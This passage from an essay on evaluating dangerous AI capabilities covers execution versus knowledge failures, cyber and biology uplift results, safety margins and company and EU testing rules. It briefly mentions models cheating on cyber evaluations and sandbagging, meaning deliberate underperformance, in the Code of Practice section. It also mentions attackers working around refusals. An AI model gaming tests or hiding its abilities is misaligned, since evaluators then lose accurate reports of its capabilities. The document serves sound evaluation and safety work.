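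The 38% mismatch includes right answers with flawed reasoning as well as wrong answers with sound reasoning, so it is not the rate of execution failures. It also includes the judge's mistakes. If understanding and correct answers always went together, a judge that was wrong 20% of the time would still produce a mismatch in 20% of cases. If the judge approved half of the cases at random, the mismatch would be about 50%, so 38% suggests only a modest connection between the two scores. Having people grade a sample of the reasoning would show how much of the mismatch comes from the judge.

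The study also found 34% inconsistency between repeated attempts at the same puzzle, so some of the wrong answers came from a solver that could get the puzzle right. This is evidence of execution failure that doesn't depend on how the judge interprets the reasoning.

### Is unreliable execution a missing capability?

Reliability is arguably a capability in itself, and a model that knows every step but cannot finish the task lacks it. Similarly, a person who can play each bar of a sonata cannot necessarily play the whole piece. Sinha and colleagues' results fit this view, since larger models carried out the same plan for longer even though this required no more knowledge. Reliability appears to improve with scale and training, as other skills do.

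The opposing argument is that an evaluator can often supply reliability from outside the model. Code, voting, fresh contexts and predictions from neighbouring positions all turned failures into successes without changing the model. By the recoverability standard, a model that succeeds with such help has the capability. Shojaee and colleagues reject tool use in their test because they want to know what a model can reason through on its own. That is reasonable to measure, but it doesn't show whether a system built around the model could complete the task.

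Pushkin and Abbé gave the models the winning strategy and divided the work into single moves, so their results show that the models could execute a plan but not that they could have found it. A fair test of the whole task would require the model to write the plan and divide up the work itself.

It also matters whether a model fails at different steps or always at the same one. A model that completes all 100 steps in 37% of attempts has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. If someone can recognise a correct result, overcoming this unreliability takes little more than extra computing power. A model that always fails at the same step will fail all ten attempts, and an evaluator has no evidence that it can do the task until someone finds a change that gets it past that step.

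## Deciding what failures count for in dangerous-capability assessments

In assessments of dangerous capabilities, such as hacking, one genuine success proves that the model can do the task under the conditions of that run. A failure is evidence of safety only if nobody with a reason to try could fix it, because after release an attacker may find a way past a step where the model always failed in testing.

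Let $C$ be all the conditions an attacker could arrange, including prompts, tools, repeated attempts and training. Let $T$ be the conditions the evaluator tested, and $p_c$ the model's success rate under condition $c$. If the attacker could arrange everything the evaluator tried, then

$$\max_{c \in T} p_c \;\le\; \max_{c \in C} p_c$$

The test result is a lower bound on what the attacker could achieve. More runs under the same conditions make the measured score more precise but give no information about conditions the evaluator didn't try. If the evaluator gave the model help that no attacker could get, such as training on secret data, the bound may not hold and the score may overstate the danger.

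Successes need checking too, since a model can pass by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, objects that the point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a developer who wants to call a model safe has to show what it can't do. The developer can get closer to an upper bound by testing at least as hard as any likely attacker would and leaving a margin for whatever the tests missed, though how hard to test and how much margin to leave both depend on who the attacker is.

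### Who could repair a failure

| Who | What they can change | Suitable standard | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | Wording, a few retries | Output standard, allowing for retries | The released product and, ideally, real users |
| Skilled team with tools | Scaffold, many attempts, missing facts, ways round refusals | Recoverability, with the team's budget | A version without safeguards, high token limits, written reasoning |
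| Holder of the weights | Everything above, plus training and internal edits | Recoverability, including training | The weights, or access to fine-tuning and hidden states |
| Developer of the next version | Training data, size and methods | None of the three; a forecast | Results from earlier models and development plans |

An ordinary user sees only the released product's output, so an evaluator can test for this case without access to the model's internals. However, evaluators tend to write better prompts than most users, and they know when an answer is wrong. Only a trial with ordinary users can show how much of the model's ability they are able to use.

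A skilled team can try many times, which helps most when success is obvious. Attackers know when they have broken into a network, so they can discard nine failed attempts and keep the tenth. A novice following bad laboratory advice may not discover the mistake for weeks, so each retry can take a long time.

A real knowledge failure can be temporary if someone downloads or steals the model's weights, because further training may add the missing knowledge. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight protein models whose developers had filtered dangerous material out of the training data. The filtering worked, but it might not withstand fine-tuning.

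Keeping one model's weights secret also gives only limited protection if another developer publishes the weights of one that is nearly as good. AISI found in July 2026 that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI warned that these results do not predict whether open models will match the more recent jumps in closed models' abilities.

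All three standards classify the current model, so none covers the improved version that its developer may release within weeks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI reported that a newer checkpoint (a later saved version of the same model) then succeeded in 6 of 10. With so few attempts, the increase could easily be due to chance. But the newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts, which was enough to overturn any earlier conclusion that models could not do it.

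Partial progress can give some warning. On The Last Ones, AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, completed 16. Counting only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 the same score as a model that failed at the first step.

### One evaluation with three scores

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 50 hacking tasks and has agreed to recommend stronger safeguards if the model can do at least half of them.

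| Result | Tasks | Running total if all of these count |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at the first attempt | 10 | 20% |
| Lost to a fault in the scaffold or scoring | 12 | 44% |
| Failed, then solved on a retry | 10 | 64% |
| Failed, then solved when given one missing fact | 8 | 80% |
| Never solved | 10 | – |

The model scores 20% if only first attempts count. It scores 64% if the evaluator also counts retries and assumes the model would have solved all 12 tasks lost to faults. Counting the tasks that needed one fact as well raises the score to 80%. The model's answers are the same in all three cases, but the first score is far below the threshold and the other two are above it.

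The 12 tasks lost to faults matter most for the middle score. If none of them count as successes, the model solved 20 of 50 tasks on first attempts or retries, or 40%. Counting all 12 as successes, as METR's guidelines allow for failures that are easy to fix, would raise the score by 24 percentage points to 64% and decide the result.

Dropping the 12 tasks is no safer. The model solved 20 of the other 38, or 53%, which is also above the threshold. That rate is representative of all 50 tasks only if the faults hit typical tasks. A scaffold has more chances to crash on long tasks, which are usually harder, so the model might well do worse on these 12 than on the rest.

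The evaluator should therefore fix the faults and rerun the 12 tasks with the same number of retries. Guessing their outcomes instead could shift the score by up to 24 points. The model needs five more successes to reach 50%. If it solves these tasks at the same rate as the other 38, it will solve about six, but has a 15% chance of solving fewer than five. If it solves only three, the score will be 46%.

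For the eight tasks that needed a fact, the evaluator has to judge how hard the fact is to find. If it is in a public manual, a skilled team would have it, so the eight successes count and the model passes the threshold with 28 tasks (56%) even if every rerun fails. If finding the fact was the difficult part of the task, the evaluator did the work the test was supposed to measure by supplying it, and the eight successes should not count.

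These eight failures are knowledge failures if the evaluator also found no trace of the fact in the model with other tests. They can still add to the danger, because an attacker could supply the missing fact. An execution failure can add nothing to the danger if no attacker could repair it. The cause of a failure helps predict which repairs will work, but the danger depends on who can carry them out.

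The ten tasks the model never solved show only that these particular repairs did not work. Before counting these failures as evidence that the model is safe even if someone has its weights, the evaluator would have to try fine-tuning it.

### What official and company rules require

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) includes several of these ideas. Developers can sign the Code to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, although signing alone does not prove compliance. The Code's rules on model testing apply to the most capable general-purpose models, those that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

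Signatories must elicit a model's capabilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They must also match the tools and scaffolds they expect legitimate users to have. Listed methods include more computing power during the test, better prompts and scaffolds, and fine-tuning. Signatories must also reduce the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, because more attempts do not reveal a skill the model keeps withholding.

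To do this, evaluators should have access under the Code, where appropriate, to logits, hidden states, written reasoning and the model version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also calls for engineers who can find and fix bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. It gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most systemic risks, and METR had half that long for its preliminary test of Claude Opus 5.5.

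The Code lets each company decide in its risk scenarios how strong an attacker to assume. Its glossary does describe one attacker, in connection with protecting models from theft, as a group about as capable as ten experienced security professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. An evaluator could use that description to set the budget for the skilled team in the table above.

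When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must add a safety margin. The Code lists under-elicitation as one reason for the margin, along with improvements in capability after the test and the chance that someone will bypass the safeguards. Companies must also account for the next version by forecasting when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached so far.

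The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but doesn't specify its size. In the invented example, a margin of ten points would mean acting at 40% instead of 50%. The evaluator could then recommend safeguards based on first attempts and retries, before rerunning anything. With a margin of five points, the decision would depend on the reruns, so two companies could follow the same rule and reach opposite decisions on the same results.

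OpenAI builds in a margin by shifting the burden of proof from danger to safety. Under its policy, a model reaches the "Critical" level for hacking if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI announced that preliminary test results were strong enough that it could not rule out this level, so it had scaled up its testing of safeguards. Under this approach, a company acts without proof that a model is dangerous if the model's failures are too few or too poorly tested to show that it is safe.

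OpenAI has also adopted much of the Code's structure. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* has risk tiers for the same four risks that the Code requires every signatory to assess: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

Anthropic has moved away from a simpler rule. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's policy began as a list of capability levels and the safeguards each would require, with a promise to pause if the safeguards were not ready. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the next threshold, which is again a safety margin without a number. Anthropic rewrote the policy substantially in February 2026. Version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy*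 (2026), in force since July, is organised around published Risk Reports and includes rules on how to choose outside reviewers and what access they get. Outside review suits an unquantified margin because someone other than the developer can judge whether it is wide enough.

### A hacking test that one model always failed

Evidence from failures can quickly go out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the UK's hardest hacking test, a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July 2026, failed every attempt to break into it. Two later OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in every run they completed.

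*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months building the test network. GPT-6.2 Astra got into it on all 12 runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours at a cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra needed 42.6 hours and $429. AISI considers the results consistent with OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold.

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12 runs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the last run, and AISI left it out of the count. The score is 92% if the stopped run counts as a failure and 100% if it is excluded. A similar test fault kept the invented model from passing 12 tasks, but this one hardly matters because a single success would already have shown that the model could break in.

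The Astra models' successes show that the network can be broken into, so Sol did not fail because the task was impossible, as some models did on Apple's River Crossing puzzle. But they don't show that Sol's failures were execution failures, because the Astra models may have learned things that Sol never did. An evaluator could narrow down the cause by starting Sol partway along a route that Astra had used.

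Other tests had already shown that Sol had considerable skill. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats it as "High" in hacking, the level below Critical. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security company compares the two models on tests with tasks of varying difficulty (success in %):

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14 | 63 |
| FrontierCyber, medium | 15 | 30 |
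| FrontierCyber, hard | 17 | 39 |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0 | 0 |
| CyScenarioBench | 27 | 59 |

On these tests, Sol was often a third to a half as successful as its successor. On Zero Energy, Sol never succeeded and its successor always did. A very hard test with a single pass mark gives little warning, because a model can improve a great deal before its score changes. Anyone who took Sol's zero to mean that such attacks were far off would have been wrong within about four months.

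The number of attempts also matters. Ten failures in ten runs are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as high as 26%. An attacker could afford many more runs. At $168 each, 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000 and have a 95% chance of producing at least one success, even if the model succeeded only once in 1,000 attempts. This assumes that the attempts are independent and go unnoticed, though someone at a real company would probably notice them.

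AISI's results may overstate the danger in other ways. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards, so the results don't show what an ordinary user of the released product could do. They apply to someone who has stolen the weights, or to a team that has found a way around the safeguards.

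### Novices in a biology laboratory

An evaluator can learn about the ordinary user from a trial of people using AI models, but little about anyone else. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. The novices worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

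Only 4 of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not significant, but with only nine successes in total, the trial could have missed a large effect. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95% confidence interval runs from a success rate about three-quarters lower with AI to one more than two and a half times as high.

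Results on the smaller steps suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), though this difference also fell just short of significance. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

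Some of the failures came from the models, which often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials in the DNA assembly task. Others came from how people used the models. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine, and Hong and colleagues suspect that novices didn't know what to ask or when to doubt an answer. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some of what they lacked was easier to learn by watching than by reading.

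Someone who cannot use a pipette accurately can fail even with perfect instructions, and that is neither a knowledge failure nor an execution failure of the model. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) removes manual skill as a factor by testing novices on biology problems at a computer. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, which is between three and four times as high. The headline figure of 4.16 is larger because it is an odds ratio. On one set of long virology questions, AI made no clear difference. Together, the studies suggest that mid-2025 models had useful knowledge that novices could often apply at a computer but much less often in the laboratory.

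A developer could reasonably cite the trial as evidence that these models gave untrained people little help with this laboratory work, but not as evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong sequence and ask a better question. Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate or applying them to models with added tools. The tested models are also now more than a year old.

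### Should knowledge count if the model never expresses it?

One objection to a strict assessment is that it overstates the risk by counting knowledge the model doesn't express. A probe can identify a correct answer only if someone else supplies it, and an attacker who could supply it would not need the model. Fine-tuning may depend on good demonstrations, which the attacker may also lack. If developers restricted every model whose hidden states contained dangerous facts, they would restrict many that nobody could misuse, and medical and security researchers would lose useful tools.

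The opposite objection is that ignoring knowledge a model has but fails to use understates the risk, because elicitation keeps improving after the test. An evaluator who doesn't let a model reason in writing, or who skips the few days' work that improved o1-preview, will record failures that a user could later fix.

The two objections reflect opposite errors in choosing $T$. The evaluator overstates the risk by including help that no attacker could get, and understates it by leaving out help that an attacker could get. People who disagree about unexpressed knowledge are therefore often disagreeing about what help attackers could get and how much elicitation will improve during the model's lifetime.

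Internal evidence is most useful as a reason to test further. If a probe finds dangerous knowledge that never appears in the outputs, the evaluator should try to elicit it with the budget a likely attacker would have. If that works, the success counts toward the model's score, and the probe is no longer needed as evidence. If it fails and the model stays on the developer's servers, the knowledge should not add to the score, because the developer can repeat the test when better methods appear and withdraw access if necessary.

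Developers have good reason to demand a wider margin before publishing a model's weights, because they cannot recall the copies if they have underestimated its capabilities. If they have overestimated them, they can still release the model after more tests. This doesn't justify counting everything a probe can read as a capability, because a probe can learn the task from the labels used to train it.

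### What to report about each failure

Readers can judge a failure only if they know what the evaluator tried, and published work often leaves this out. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched 112,303 records and found 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in fields such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers they could read in full gave the evaluation date. Among papers on models that can reason before answering, 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Of the abstracts, 52.5% drew conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the models tested.

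The models were often weak as well. The median paper tested one that was 10.45 points behind the best available at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of ability. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. However, Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date of testing for most papers. Among the 746 rated papers that stated the date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Errors in the estimated dates may have inflated the overall gap, or researchers who report dates may also choose newer models.

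Small handicaps can add up. In an illustration by Gringras and Salahshoor, nine settings that each preserve 90% of a model's performance together preserve only 39%, if their effects are independent. In practice the effects overlap, since extra reasoning can make up for a poor prompt. The audit shows that a reader who finds the statement "AI cannot do this" usually can't check whether the researchers used the model well. It doesn't show that better settings would have reversed any particular result, and it covers academic papers, not companies' safety tests.

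For safety tests, the Code of Practice requires companies to tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and scored the results. They must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random samples matter because a company could otherwise pick failures that look hopeless. But five samples from 50 tasks would miss most of the failures in the invented example, so each failed task needs a short record of its own. Here is one for a task that the model solved only when given a fact:

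| What to state | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Where the model failed | Step 6 of 9, where it used an outdated command |
| Faults in the test | None found in the transcript; a reference program completes the task |
| Model and settings | Exact version and date; safeguards off, reasoning on, command-line tools, 10 million tokens |
| Attempts | 0 of 10, so the true success rate could be as high as 26% |
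| Repairs that failed | A reworded prompt and a better scaffold, 0 of 10 each |
| Smallest repair that worked | The current command, added to the prompt: 8 of 10 |
| Who could make it | Anyone who reads the public manual |
| Repairs not tried | Fine-tuning |
| Classification | Knowledge failure |
| How it counts | As a success for a skilled team, and as a failure for a user who would not look up the command |

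The record should keep the last two entries separate, so that a reader who assumes a different attacker can change the score without repeating the diagnosis. It should also list the repairs nobody tried, because a later evaluator can start with those.
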